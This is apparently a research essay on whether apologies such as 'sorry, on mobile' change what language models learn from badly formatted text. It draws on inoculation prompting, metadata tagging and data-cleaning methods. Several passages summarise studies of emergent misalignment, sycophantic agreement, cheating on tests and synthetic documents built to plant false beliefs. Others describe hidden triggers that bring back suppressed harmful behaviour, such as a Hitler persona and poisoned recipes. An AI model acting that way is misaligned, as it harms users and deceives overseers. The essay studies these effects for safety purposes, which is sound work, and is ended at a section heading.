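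In a remark like "sorry, on mobile", the apology may be more useful to a newcomer than the excuse. Listeners in the pen experiments were learning how one woman talks, and they learned nothing about anyone else from the pen. A newcomer wants to know what a whole group expects, and an apology addressed to the group is some guide to that, even if the newcomer doesn't believe the excuse.

Readers also have more time than listeners. A listener has to identify each sound within a fraction of a second, and Liu and Jaeger think that speed may limit the kinds of information people can use. Someone about to post on a forum for the first time can scroll up, reread three apologies and conclude that blocks of text are bad manners. Explanations in words had little effect on listeners in the drunk-speaker experiment, but they might have more effect on readers.

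The largest difference is that a newcomer to a forum sees less evidence of the outside cause than learners in the experiments did. When those learners were given an outside cause, it accompanied every instance it was meant to explain, so all eight odd sounds in the tongue-twister condition came in tongue twisters. On a forum where 10% of tool-made blocks carry an apology, a newcomer sees nine unexplained blocks for each one with an apology, and has to work out that the nine are probably faults too. Many people might just as easily conclude that most members are content with blocks and a few are fussy.

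Researchers could test this without much difficulty by creating a mock forum full of posts in unbroken blocks of text and asking newcomers to read some, then write their own. They would vary how many of the posts carried an apology, from none to all, and count the paragraph breaks in what the newcomers wrote. To separate the effect of naming a cause from that of expressing regret, they would show some newcomers "posting from my phone", some "sorry this is one big block", and some a remark that contained both. They could also ask the newcomers what they thought of the posters, to find out whether the people who forgive unbroken blocks are the ones who write them.

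## What a language model learns from text that contains the remark

A newcomer to a forum can reread old apologies before posting, but a language model in training just predicts each post from the first token to the last. An apology can affect what the model learns only through those predictions, so its position in the post matters a great deal.

### What a remark can reach

The penalties for the tokens of a document add up to its loss. For a document of T tokens, this is

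L = −Σ log₂ P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to T

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and the model computes its probability from the earlier tokens alone. If a post begins "on mobile, sorry for formatting", the model can use those words to predict everything that follows, including whether the next sentence starts a new paragraph. If the post ends with "edit: sorry, on mobile", the model has already predicted the paragraphs above, so the edit doesn't change the penalties for those predictions. The same is true of "Sent from my iPhone" at the foot of an email, and of "*their" in the message after "there".

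An invented forum shows what the order changes. Take the thousand blocks of text from the earlier example, 43 of which carried a remark, and add 4,000 posts with proper paragraphs, 17 of which carry the same apology out of habit. Suppose a model has learned these frequencies exactly, and treat the remark and the block as single events. For a post that contains both, it pays these penalties:

| Order | Penalty for the remark | Penalty for the block | Total |
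|---|---|---|---|
| Remark first | 6.4 bits | 0.5 bits | 6.9 bits |
| Block first | 4.5 bits | 2.3 bits | 6.9 bits |

The total loss is the same in either order because P(remark) × P(block | remark) equals P(block) × P(remark | block). But the loss on the block is much lower when the remark comes first, because the model can then use the remark to predict the block.

The more surprising a token is, the more the model changes. The model gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Training pushes up the score of the token that came next in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model had given it. Suppose that at the end of a sentence in an unbroken block of text, the model gives a new paragraph a 30% chance and carrying on a 70% chance. The text carries on, so the push is 0.3. If an apology at the top has lowered the chance of a new paragraph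 to 10%, the push is only 0.1, and the model learns about a third as much from that spot about leaving out breaks.

However, most of the blocks have no apology. On the invented forum, 20% of all posts are blocks. Among the 4,940 posts without a remark, 957 are blocks, or 19.4%. A model that knew the frequencies exactly should therefore write a block 19.4% of the time when it begins a post without an apology. If everyone whose breaks the tool removed had said so at the top, the figure would be 13%, the same as among posts that the tool left alone. Nearly all of that improvement is lost because so few of them say so. The loss also gives the model no reason to discount the 360 tool-made blocks whose writers didn't mention the tool, since a model that expected paragraphs there would have a higher loss.

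A remark might still help indirectly. Posts from phones probably have other things in common, such as certain typos. If the apologies help a model learn what phone posts look like, it may predict unbroken blocks of text mainly in such posts, and would then write in paragraphs when someone asks for a carefully edited article.

A remark at the end of a post could contribute to this too. To predict "sorry for formatting" after a block of text, the model needs some internal record that the paragraph breaks are missing, and training adjusts how it processes the earlier text so that it keeps one. In a thread, an edit at the end of one post also comes before the replies, so it can affect the model's predictions about them.

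### Labels before and after the text

In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) tested placing metadata, or information about a document, before and after its text. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on educational web pages, and labelled about nine in ten of them with the page's web address, a score for its educational quality, or a description of its topic and format. The loss included labels placed after the text but not those placed before it, so the model could use the labels before the text without having to predict them.

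A model trained on text with the web address or a finely graded quality score at the top needed 60 billion tokens to match the test results an ordinary model reached after 100 billion. With the most useful labels at the end, it needed 80 billion. So a model can gain something from learning to predict a label, though less than from having the label in advance.

The final differences in average score across nine tests were small. The ordinary model scored 46.7, the one with web addresses at the top 47.7, and the best of those with labels at the end 47.3. A model with the same five meaningless tokens at the top of each document scored 47.1, so a gain of this size does not prove that the model used the information in the label.

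Fan and colleagues also studied writing style, which is closer to the subject of a disowning remark. They trained small classifiers to identify which of 13 *Guardian* writers had written an article from a model's internal activity on it. The classifiers were least accurate with the ordinary model and did better with web addresses, whether these came before or after the text. Putting the address at the end had barely changed the average test score (46.8), yet the model's internal activity carried more information about style. This makes it plausible that a line at the foot of an email can shape how a model represents the email above it. A default signature is much like one of these labels, since software adds it and it names a source without passing judgement.

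Disowning remarks make poorer labels. Fan and colleagues saw no benefit from putting coarse labels at the top of pages, such as a quality score with only three levels, and "on mobile" is about as coarse as a label can be. The remarks are also rare. The invented forum has 60 of them in 5,000 posts, while Fan and colleagues labelled nearly every page. Their tests also did not measure whether a model keeps the habits of phone posts out of its ordinary writing, and it may fail to do so even if it holds a good deal of information about style.

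### Calling for the trait during training

Inoculation prompting is a more direct way to stop a model from picking up a habit. Researchers put an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait before the training examples, and leave it out when they use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Inoculation Prompting* with fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They rewrote the answers to school maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. After fine-tuning on these, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also answered unrelated questions that way.

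They then repeated the training with "You always speak in Spanish" before every example. When they tested the new model without that line, it answered in English but often still in capitals. When they trained with a line about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with ordinary letters. The line about Spanish also made GPT-4.1 worse at learning to write in capitals, but this did not happen with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B.

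In another experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers that were half in Spanish and half in French. With no added instruction, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before only the Spanish training answers, the model reliably answered in French.

That set-up resembles a forum where an apology appears in every block of text and in no other post. But simple frequencies could explain the result, because every training answer without the instruction was in French. A meaningless line in front of the Spanish answers might have had the same effect.

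Frequencies can't explain the result of the experiment with capitals. Every training example included the instruction, so the model had no examples of how to answer without it and had to extrapolate. After training with the line about Spanish, the model answered in capitals but not in Spanish when the instruction was absent. The line about capitals had the opposite effect, so the content of the instruction must have mattered.

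Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. When the instruction already makes Spanish probable, the 1 − p from above is small and the model learns little from a Spanish answer, but it still learns from the capitals, which remain improbable.

### What a cue needs

If that explanation is right, an irrelevant line should not work. Tan and colleagues tested this with a more serious fault. Models trained on examples to write code with security holes sometimes also give hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. An instruction stating that "the code you write often has a subtle error of some sort" largely prevented this. A sentence of similar style about users often asking for code did not prevent it, and neither did a meaningless string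 of symbols.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) also found that irrelevant instructions such as "Answer in English" worked poorly. In four of their five comparisons, the instructions that brought out a trait most strongly before training tended to suppress it best afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model on 24,000 real replies from Change My View, a Reddit community where people invite others to argue with them, choosing replies that were both persuasive and abusive. Telling the model during training to "Write a very mean and disrespectful response" made its later replies less abusive. Blunter instructions worked better than mild ones, but an instruction to write something that would trigger a moderation tool did not work.

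That failure suggests that "on mobile" may not work well as a cue either, since it also mentions a piece of technology and leaves the fault unstated. "Sorry this is one big block" seems a better cue because it names the fault. But a cue can work without naming the trait if the model has already learned to connect the two, as Tan and colleagues showed with two made-up characters.

1. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in capitals after "You are Alice" and in Spanish after "You are Bob". After an ordinary prompt, it continued to answer in ordinary English.
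2. They trained it again on answers in capitalised Spanish, with either "You are Alice" or "You are Bob" in front of every example.
3. They removed the line and measured how probable the model found capitalised English and uncapitalised Spanish.

"You are Bob" kept the Spanish from spreading about as well as "You always speak in Spanish" did. The average log-probability of ordinary Spanish answers levelled off at around −5, a probability below 1% if the logarithms are natural. "You are Alice" should have kept capitals from spreading in the same way, but its effect was much weaker. Both associations came from the same training, and it isn't clear why Bob's worked so much better.

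"On mobile" might work as Bob did if the model was trained on enough badly formatted posts that begin that way. But the model would have to learn the association from much the same posts that the association is supposed to explain, so the first few thousand apologies would have little effect.

Explanations elsewhere could teach the connection sooner. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) gave a 120-billion-parameter model a new token that stood for a "quarantine" setting. They trained it on about 300 million tokens of documents in which AI systems behaved badly in quarantine. About a third of the documents concerned dangerous advice, and the rest concerned systems that went rogue, for instance by deceiving people, or that helped malicious users. The documents included commentary that the setting caused the behaviour and that the same systems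 behaved well elsewhere. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on dangerous advice, with the new token in the instructions. When tested without the token, the model gave dangerous advice on similar questions 21% of the time. A model fine-tuned with the same token in its instructions, but not trained on the documents, did so 49% of the time.

The commentary resembles an excuse, since it admits that the behaviour was bad and blames the circumstances. It also affected what the model learned from different documents later. A remark such as "edit: sorry, on mobile" can't change any prediction about the post above it. But if natural remarks work the way the commentary did, thousands of them, along with help pages about how Reddit joins lines, might change what a model learns from the next unbroken block it is trained on.

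O'Brien and colleagues also wrote some of the dangerous advice in German, in capitals, or in the style of Shakespeare. These styles still spread to the model's ordinary answers, while the dangerous advice became rarer. The documents had blamed the quarantine for harmful behaviour but not for German, so an explanation can apply to one feature of a text without affecting others. An apology for formatting would ideally work the same way, affecting only what the model learns from the formatting. But the method did not work reliably on a smaller and a larger model of the same family, and ordinary inoculation prompting worked better. It also took 300 million tokens to explain a single tag, far more explanation than any forum excuse gets.

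Another reason for caution is that most web text, including forum posts, goes into a model before it has learned to follow instructions, and inoculation may be weaker at that stage. The evidence is mixed. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Riché and Warncke in which inoculation had only a weak effect on such base models. Wichers and colleagues got it to work on one base model, which they trained on programs that cheated by passing only the test they had been shown, paired with instructions that asked for cheating. Those instructions had produced no cheating before training, but using them in training still reduced cheating afterwards.

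### Asking for a fault and regretting one

A person would treat the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" very differently from the apology "sorry for the formatting", but it is less obvious that a program predicting text would. On the invented forum, 43 of the 60 posts with an apology were blocks, compared with 20% of posts in general, so the apology makes a block much more likely, just as an instruction to write one would. If all that matters is how much a line reduces the surprise in the rest of the text, an apology should work as well as an instruction.

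Some successful cues described the circumstances instead of requesting the trait. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on maths problems where the user proposed an answer, which was always right, and the model praised the user and agreed. Afterwards the model also tended to agree with wrong answers. Most prompts that stated during training that the user was correct reduced this tendency, but prompts that told the model to say the user was correct did poorly. Giving a reason for the agreement seems to have been enough. Wording also mattered, as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

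Researchers had earlier seen something similar with insecure code. When the user in the training examples wanted faulty code for a security class, the model did not give hostile answers elsewhere. Tan and colleagues think the teaching context acts as an inoculation. In Austin's terms it is a justification, because it is not wrong to write bad code for students to find fault with. Unlike an apology, none of these cues is an admission that the behaviour was a fault.

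### False documents with a warning at the top

A disclaimer above a text has been much less effective in research on factual claims. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how firmly a model holds a false claim after training on it. They had another model write 40,000 documents as if the claim were true, for instance that bakers should heat the oven to 450°F for cakes, and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on them together with ordinary web pages. They then tested whether the model used the claim in its answers, recipes and estimates, and whether it still held to the claim when challenged. For plausible claims, it usually did. They use "believe" in this limited sense.

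In a further experiment, the researchers put a disclaimer at the top of every document. The short version stated that somebody had written the document to be "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". The long version also summarized the false claims and pointed out which parts were wrong. Another variant labeled the document a fake from "Makebelievistan". The disclaimers weakened belief in absurd claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones. But when the researchers showed a model these documents and asked if they were trustworthy, it easily picked out the disclaimer and identified the documents as false.

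So the model could use the warning to answer a question, but the warning had little or no effect on what the model learned. The same may be true of apologies, which are also comments on the text they accompany. A model could explain that "sorry, on mobile" means the writer didn't intend the block of text, and still have learned to write in blocks.

The result also counts against the idea that a cue only has to reduce surprise. The long disclaimer summarized much of what the document was about to claim, which should have made the document easier to predict, but the model still adopted the belief. Perhaps the summary reinforced the belief by repeating the claims.

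Slocum and colleagues succeeded when they trained the model on conversations with an instruction that set out the false claims, called them false, and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer treated the claims as true. The conversational format can't fully explain this, because plain disclaimers in conversations also failed for plausible claims. The researchers suspect that the instruction gave the model a role to play, and that the training changed that role but not the model's ordinary answers. The same instruction helped less at the top of documents.

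This fits the inoculation experiments fairly well, since "pretend this is true" is an instruction to produce the behaviour in the training examples, while a disclaimer only comments on it. If that is the important difference, "sorry for the formatting" probably wouldn't keep a model from learning the bad formatting, because it is also only a comment.

But facts depend less on context than style does. The right temperature for a cake doesn't depend on who is asking, so what a model learns about it in one context is useful in others. Layout and spelling differ between emails, poems and court judgments, and a model has to track these differences to predict text. A model may therefore learn to tie a style to "on mobile" more easily than it learns to tie a claim to a disclaimer. Slocum and colleagues found some evidence for this. They put the same short tag before every document and did not train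 the model to predict the tag. The model then raised the false claim less often in unrelated conversations, although it believed the claim about as firmly as before. How readily a model brings up a claim is closer to a habit of style than to a belief.

### When the habit comes back

Even if remarks do teach a model to keep tool-made blocks out of its ordinary writing, the model may still produce them when a prompt contains certain words. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that traits suppressed by inoculation often came back when a prompt resembled the training context.

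In one of their experiments, the training set included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography without naming him, all in a distinctive format. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked in that format. They then trained ten more models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of the ten almost never gave the false name when tested without an instruction. Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the name back at substantial rates.

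Riché and colleagues found the same kind of leak in three other set-ups, where the unwanted trait returned after prompts that negated the training instruction, copied its sentence structure, or merely shared a word with it, such as "evil". They avoided this by putting the trait into a removable add-on to the model instead of a line of text. With the simplest version of the add-on, they found no such triggers in those set-ups, but a forum post can't include an add-on.

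This can happen even when nobody writes a cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained something poisonous, while the rest were safe. The model gave no harmful answers to ordinary test questions, but when the question was about being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful. The model had tied the behaviour to the subject. A model might similarly tie blocks of text to typos or to talk of apps, whether or not anyone had apologised.

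In one comparison, repeating the instruction brought out misaligned answers about 12% of the time when the model had trained on answers it wrote itself under that instruction, and about 22% of the time when another model had written them. Forum posts are other people's writing, so they resemble the second case.

A user might type "on mobile, sorry for typos, how do I descale a kettle?" If the model has learned that text after "on mobile" is untidy, it could answer in one long block, or with typos of its own. That would be the wrong response, since short paragraphs matter most on a small screen. If the link is as loose as those Dubiński and colleagues found, "I'm not on mobile any more" or a question about mobile phone contracts could have the same effect.

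A user's "on mobile" may affect a chatbot's replies less than this suggests. On a forum, the person who writes the remark also writes the unbroken block of text, and somebody else writes the reply, often at a computer. A model trained on whole threads should learn that the remark affects the rest of that post but not the answers, which are what a chatbot writes. The danger seems greater when the user asks it to continue or tidy up the post, because the model then writes in the voice of the person who apologised.

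### A test in four versions

None of these experiments used excuses that people had written about their own text. A fairly simple one could come closer. Start with 10,000 forum posts that have proper paragraphs and no remarks, and let a program remove the paragraph breaks from 5,000 of them, picked at random. Chance then decides which posts are blocks, so nothing about the writers or their subjects can explain a difference. Make four copies of the collection that differ only in a line attached to some of the blocks:

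- "on mobile, sorry for formatting" at the top;
- "edit: sorry for formatting, on mobile" at the end;
- no line;
- an irrelevant line of about the same length at the top, such as "long-time reader, first-time poster".

A researcher could fine-tune the same model on each copy, then ask each resulting model for posts on new subjects without mentioning devices or formatting. The researcher would then count how many of the posts are blocks of text.

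The test includes an irrelevant line because a model can learn to associate a habit with any fixed line, whatever it says. Riché and colleagues report that this can happen even with traits the line doesn't describe. If every block had a line at the top and no other post did, a model could learn to write paragraphs whenever the line was missing. The test therefore also needs partial coverage, with the line on only some of the blocks. The table shows how many blocks a model should write after a neutral prompt if it has learned only the frequencies.

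| Line attached to the blocks | Expected blocks if 10% of them carry the line | Expected blocks if all of them do |
|---|---|---|
| Apology at the top | 47% | 0% |
| Apology at the end | 50% | 50% |
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Irrelevant line at the top | 47% | 0% |

The 10% column matters most because it can show whether the model carried something over from the 500 blocks with an apology to the 4,500 without one. It would have done so if the apology at the top reduced the share of blocks to 35% while the irrelevant line left it at 47%. If the share were 47% in both cases, the model would have learned only the frequencies.

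The version with the apology at the end tests whether learning to predict the apology changes how the model writes. The apology can't help the model predict the block above it, so if blocks became rarer than in the version with no line, learning to predict the apology must have caused the change. The apology has to count towards the loss. If it didn't, and each post were a separate document, the training would be the same as with no line.

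One training run of each version would not be enough. With one mild prompt, "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of Dubiński and colleagues' models never called themselves Hitler and others did so 90% of the time, although their training differed only in its random starting conditions. If the share of blocks varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, ten runs of each version would give the difference between two versions a standard error of about 2.2 points. A fall from 47% to 40% would then be fairly convincing, but 47% and 50% would be too close to tell apart. Measuring the probability of a paragraph break at fixed places in a text would also help, because it detects changes too small to show in a count.

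Three additions would make the results easier to interpret. A version with the instruction "write this without paragraph breaks" would show how well ordinary inoculation works on the same posts. Testing "on mobile" and "sorry this is one big block" separately would show whether the stated cause or the regret produces the effect. Putting all the posts in lower case would show whether an apology for formatting also affects other habits. After the neutral prompts, the researchers should also try "on mobile", "not on mobile" and "typed at my desk", and ask the model both to continue such a post and to reply to one.

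An existing model's training data will already include "on mobile" many times, so a positive result would not show where the model had learned the connection. To find out, the researchers could use posts that blame an invented device for their blocks of text. They could fine-tune one model on the posts alone, and another first on a few thousand complaints that the device ruins paragraphs and then on the same posts.

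## Using the remarks to label training data

People who prepare training text can find remarks like "sorry, on mobile", work out which features of the text they concern, and change or label the text before training starts. Ideally, a few hundred posts with such remarks would be enough to train a program to recognise thousands of similar posts whose writers never mentioned the tool.

### From remark to classifier

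Suppose a team wants to find the forum posts whose paragraph breaks the site removed.

1. The team searches for phrases such as "on mobile" and "sorry for formatting", and discards those that don't blame a tool, such as "on mobile, so I'll keep this short".
2. It works out which feature each remark disowns. For "*their", a program can look back a line or two for the most similar word. For "sorry for formatting", it has to check what is wrong with the post, and drop the post if nothing is.
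3. It cuts the remark out of the text, but records it in a separate field with the date and the forum.
4. It trains a classifier to predict from the remaining text which posts had a remark.
5. It runs the classifier on every post, then deletes, repairs or tags the ones with high scores.

If the team left the remarks in, the classifier would learn to detect the words "on mobile" and would find only the posts the team already had. Replies can also reveal the label ("no worries about the formatting!"), so the team has to remove those too. The team should also test the classifier on writers who are not in the training data, because it may only learn to recognise a few people who apologise a lot.

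### Labels that writers supplied themselves

Nobody seems to have trained such a classifier on remarks that blame a tool, but researchers have built large collections from other kinds of remarks about text. Reddit users, for example, often end a sarcastic comment with "/s". Like a disowning remark, the tag signals how to take the words before it, though it assigns no blame.

For *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm* (2017), Khodak, Saunshi and Vodrahalli collected 533 million Reddit comments, of which 1.34 million were tagged "/s" for sarcasm. They included a comment only if its writer had used "/s" by that month, because a missing tag means little if the writer has never heard of it. They also left out replies to sarcastic comments, since people tend to join in the joke without tagging it.

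They then checked 500 tagged and 500 untagged comments by hand. In 1% of the tagged comments, "/s" was not a sarcasm tag, and 2% of the untagged comments were clearly sarcastic. Untagged comments outnumber tagged ones by about 400 to 1, so 2% of them is more than ten million comments. The tag therefore marks only about 11% of sarcastic comments. The 2% figure comes from just ten comments, so the tag's true coverage could be anywhere from about 6% to 21%. It would be lower if the collection included people who never use the tag.

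A classifier also needs some evidence in the text that remains. Khodak and colleagues showed five people pairs of replies to the same comment and asked which one was sarcastic. Individually, they were right 82% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 92% of the time. A simple classifier that counted pairs of neighbouring words was right 76% of the time. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a set of difficult tests for language models, reuses the collection but notes that many of the comments make sense only with the picture or article they responded to. It drops examples that are under 100 characters or have no reply, which leaves 679 out of 64,666.

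Blocks of text may be worse in this respect. Without the apology, a block that the site made can look exactly like one that the writer chose, and the classifier has to rely on other clues, such as typos.

The second collection comes from GitHub, where programmers attach a short message to each commit, or set of changes. Hagiwara and Mita (2019), in *GitHub Typo Corpus*, searched 43,462 projects for commits whose message contained the word "typo". After they removed edits to program code and commits with more than ten edits, they had 353,055 edits, each with the line before and after the change.

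Fluent speakers sorted 200 edits in each of three languages, taken from commits whose messages mentioned a typo. About a third of the edits changed the meaning of the line instead of correcting an error, because programmers had made other changes in the same commit. "Sorry for formatting" could mislead in the same way if a program applied it to everything odd about a post.

Hagiwara and Mita dealt with this by training a classifier for each language on the sorted edits. Each classifier considered whether the edit made the line more predictable to a language model, how much of the line it changed, and whether it changed only numbers. In English, 87% of the edits the classifier accepted were real corrections, and it found 97% of the real ones, so a few hundred hand-sorted examples were enough to clean up a very noisy label.

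The word "typo" doesn't reliably show what caused an error. The collection's examples include "trys" corrected to "tries" and "it's functions" corrected to "its functions", which look more like poor spelling than slips of the finger. The person who fixed an error may also not be the one who made it. The collection can still show what programmers count as errors.

### Cleaning that keeps the errors

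People who prepare email for research or training often strip out signatures, which are repetitive and full of names and phone numbers. This removes lines like "Sent from my iPhone" and "Sent from my phone, please excuse typos", but leaves the typos in the body of the email. A reader who saw the signature could guess that "fat" for "far" was typed on a phone, but a model is trained on the error without that clue.

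Filters that delete lines found in thousands of documents can also delete forum apologies such as "On mobile, sorry for formatting," because so many people write them.

The team can easily avoid this by recording the line before deleting it. One field could hold the device the line names, and another could record whether the wording matches the default exactly, to separate default signatures from excuses people wrote. Neither field needs to contain a name or phone number.

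### Ten thousand blocks and 430 remarks

Suppose the team has collected 10,000 posts, each an unbroken block of text. The site produced 4,000 of the blocks and the writers chose the other 6,000, but the team doesn't know this. As in the earlier invented example, 10% of the blocks produced by the site and 0.5% of those chosen by writers carry a remark that blames the tool.

That makes 400 true remarks and 30 false ones, so 93% of the 430 labels are correct. But the remarks leave 3,600 tool-made blocks unmarked. Deleting the 430 posts would hardly be worth the trouble, since the tool's share of the remainder would only fall from 40% to 37.6%.

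The team does better to treat the other 9,570 posts as unknown, because more than a third of the labels would be wrong if it treated them all as chosen. Statisticians call this learning from positive and unlabelled examples. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) describes the same problem in a database of proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes. A protein missing from the database might do something else, or it might belong there but not have been added yet.

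Write s = 1 for a post with a remark, y = 1 for a tool-made block, and x for the rest of the text. A classifier trained on the remarks estimates P(s = 1 | x), the chance that a post with this text has a remark. Elkan and Noto make two assumptions: only tool-made posts have remarks, and every tool-made post has the same chance c of having one, whatever its text. Then

P(s = 1 | x) = c × P(y = 1 | x), so P(y = 1 | x) = P(s = 1 | x) / c

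Here c is the coverage. If it is 10% and the classifier gives a post an 8% chance of having a remark, the post has an 80% chance of being tool-made. Knowing that the post has no remark lowers that chance to 78%. Elkan and Noto then train a second classifier, counting such a post as 78% of a tool-made example and 22% of a chosen one.

The same division gives the tool's share of the whole collection. Remarks appear in 4.3% of the posts, and 4.3% divided by 10% is 43%. The true share is 40%, and the extra three points come from the 30 false remarks, which the method assumes don't exist. If the team knew the rate of false remarks, q, it could correct for them:

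tool's share = (r − q) / (c − q) = (4.3% − 0.5%) / (10% − 0.5%) = 40%

where r is the share of posts with a remark. False remarks do more damage when true ones are rare. With a coverage of 1% and the same 0.5% of false remarks, there would be 40 true remarks and 30 false ones, and the simple division would put the tool's share at 70%.

Finding c is harder. The 430 remarks could come from 4,300 tool-made blocks if c is 10%, or from 8,600 if c is 5%. As *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) explains, missing labels can mean that positive examples are scarce or that people rarely label them, and we can't tell which from the data without further assumptions.

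Elkan and Noto estimate c by averaging the classifier's scores on held-out labelled examples. In a simulation where 20% of the positive examples had labels, their estimate was 19.3%. But their proof requires the text of a labelled example to leave no doubt that it is positive. If tool-made and chosen blocks look the same, the best possible classifier would give every post a 4.3% chance of having a remark. The team would then take 4.3% as the coverage, divide 4.3% by 4.3%, and conclude that the site had made all 10,000 blocks.

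A team that only wants to find the most suspicious posts doesn't need c, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order. The scores still have to reflect how suspicious each post is.

### When the people who apologise are unusual

Tool-made posts almost certainly don't all have the same chance of a remark. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, survey methods that let the chance of a label, which they call the propensity score, vary between examples. Their example is medical records, where a sick person's chance of having a diagnosis depends on how bad the symptoms are and on the person's social and economic position.

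Suppose that half of the 4,000 tool-made blocks are long, and that writers apologise for 18% of the long ones and 2% of the short ones. There are still 400 true remarks and coverage is still 10%, but 90% of the labelled artefacts are now long. If the site made 40% of the blocks of each length, then, ignoring false remarks, dividing each remark rate by 10% would put the tool's share at 72% for long blocks and 8% for short ones. The team would flag many long blocks that their writers had chosen and miss nearly all the short artefacts. The estimate for the whole collection would still be about right, which could give the team false confidence in its other results.

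That overall estimate will also be wrong if the coverage is measured on people who apologise at a different rate from those who wrote the posts. On a beginners' forum, where people are anxious to please, writers might apologise for 20% of the blocks the site made. A team that applied this figure to the 10,000 posts would put the tool's share at 21.5%, about half the true share.

Sometimes we can guess which positive examples are more likely to be labelled. Bekker and Davis discuss a case where the clearest ones are, as when doctors more often recognise a disease with obvious symptoms. The classifier's ranking is then still correct, even though its probabilities are wrong. Complaints about autocorrect may be like this, since a wildly inappropriate word is both easier to blame on software and more likely to make someone complain. Sarcasm probably works the other way, because Reddit users may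 leave out "/s" when they think the joke is obvious. Subtle sarcasm would then be overrepresented among the tagged examples.

### Delete, repair or tag?

Deleting the posts with remarks is the simplest option, but it discards useful text. A block of text without paragraph breaks may still be a good explanation of how to fix a boiler. Deletion also removes the apologies, which are evidence of a norm.

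Strict deletion can also make a model worse. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a language model with 196 billion parameters, describes tests of a code filter that counted how many quality rules each file broke. Keeping only files that broke no rules removed too much, and keeping everything let in too much noise. Accepting files with up to six violations gave the best results.

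Repair works well when the original can be recovered. The site's stored Markdown may still contain the writer's line breaks, and a correction like "*their" gives the intended word. Otherwise, a program has to guess where the paragraphs should go. If the classifier flags 3,000 posts and is right about 80% of them, the program will add paragraph breaks to 600 posts whose writers didn't want them.

Tagging leaves the post's text unchanged. The team puts a short label, such as "editor removed line breaks", at the top, where it can affect the model's predictions. They can correct the label later if it is wrong. Most of the evidence for this approach comes from labels that name a document's source.

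In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the website's name above each document for the first 90% of training, then left it out for the last 10%. They call the method MeCo. A model of 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten tests, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so MeCo used a third less data.

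Gao and colleagues also tried deletion, using a classifier to keep the best 70% of a larger pool of documents. The model trained on those documents scored 56.0. This is only mild evidence for tagging over deletion, because an earlier filter had already applied the same classifier to the pool and probably removed the worst documents. They ran each version once, and none of the ten tests concerned layout or spelling.

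Another experiment measured something closer to a writing habit, the toxicity of text that the models generated at random. Starting the text with Wikipedia's web address made it less toxic, and the effect was stronger for the MeCo model. A model trained with device tags might similarly write tidier posts after a desktop tag.

The final stage without tags was essential. When Gao and colleagues kept the addresses on every document to the end, the model scored only 50.3 on tests that didn't supply one. For artefacts, this stage would need some care, because a model trained on thousands of untagged tool-made blocks at the end can still learn them as ordinary writing. The team could fill this stage with posts that the classifier labels safe.

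The tags don't seem to need a meaning. When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, the score stayed at 56.7, so marking which documents belong together may be enough. A device tag could then be an arbitrary code, but the model couldn't learn from the code that anything was wrong with the posts in the group. It could learn that only from an apology or from the team's choice of text for the final stage.

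Tags also have a drawback. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained small models on sequences from artificial grammars. Each grammar had five levels, with two possible sets of rules at each, making 32 grammars. In training, half of the sequences had tags that identified the rules for one, three or all five levels. The researchers then tested whether the models could grammatically complete an untagged sequence from its opening.

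| Levels tagged in training | 5-token start | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Given only five tokens, the models trained with detailed tags almost always failed, because they had relied on the tags and had not learned to work out the grammar from so little text. With 25 tokens, they caught up with the untagged model, and some did slightly better.

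The MeCo tests would not have revealed this weakness, because the main ones put five worked examples before each question. A chatbot often gets much less text. If a model had relied on detailed tags to tell phone posts from edited articles, a user who typed only five words might get the wrong style. A single tag for whether the editor removed the line breaks is closer to the version with one tagged level, which lost almost nothing on short prompts.

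StepFun has already used tags on a large scale. Above each training text for Step 3.5 Flash, it placed a line giving the content type, language, subject area and source. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model also had to predict the tags. StepFun then left them out of the loss, hypothesizing that the model had learned how to use them. Gao and colleagues had excluded their tags from the loss from the start because including them slightly lowered their scores. StepFun doesn't compare the tagged model with an untagged one, so its report is evidence that tagging is practical but doesn't show how much it helps. A field for the device or editor would fit easily into such a line.

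### Checks that need no remark

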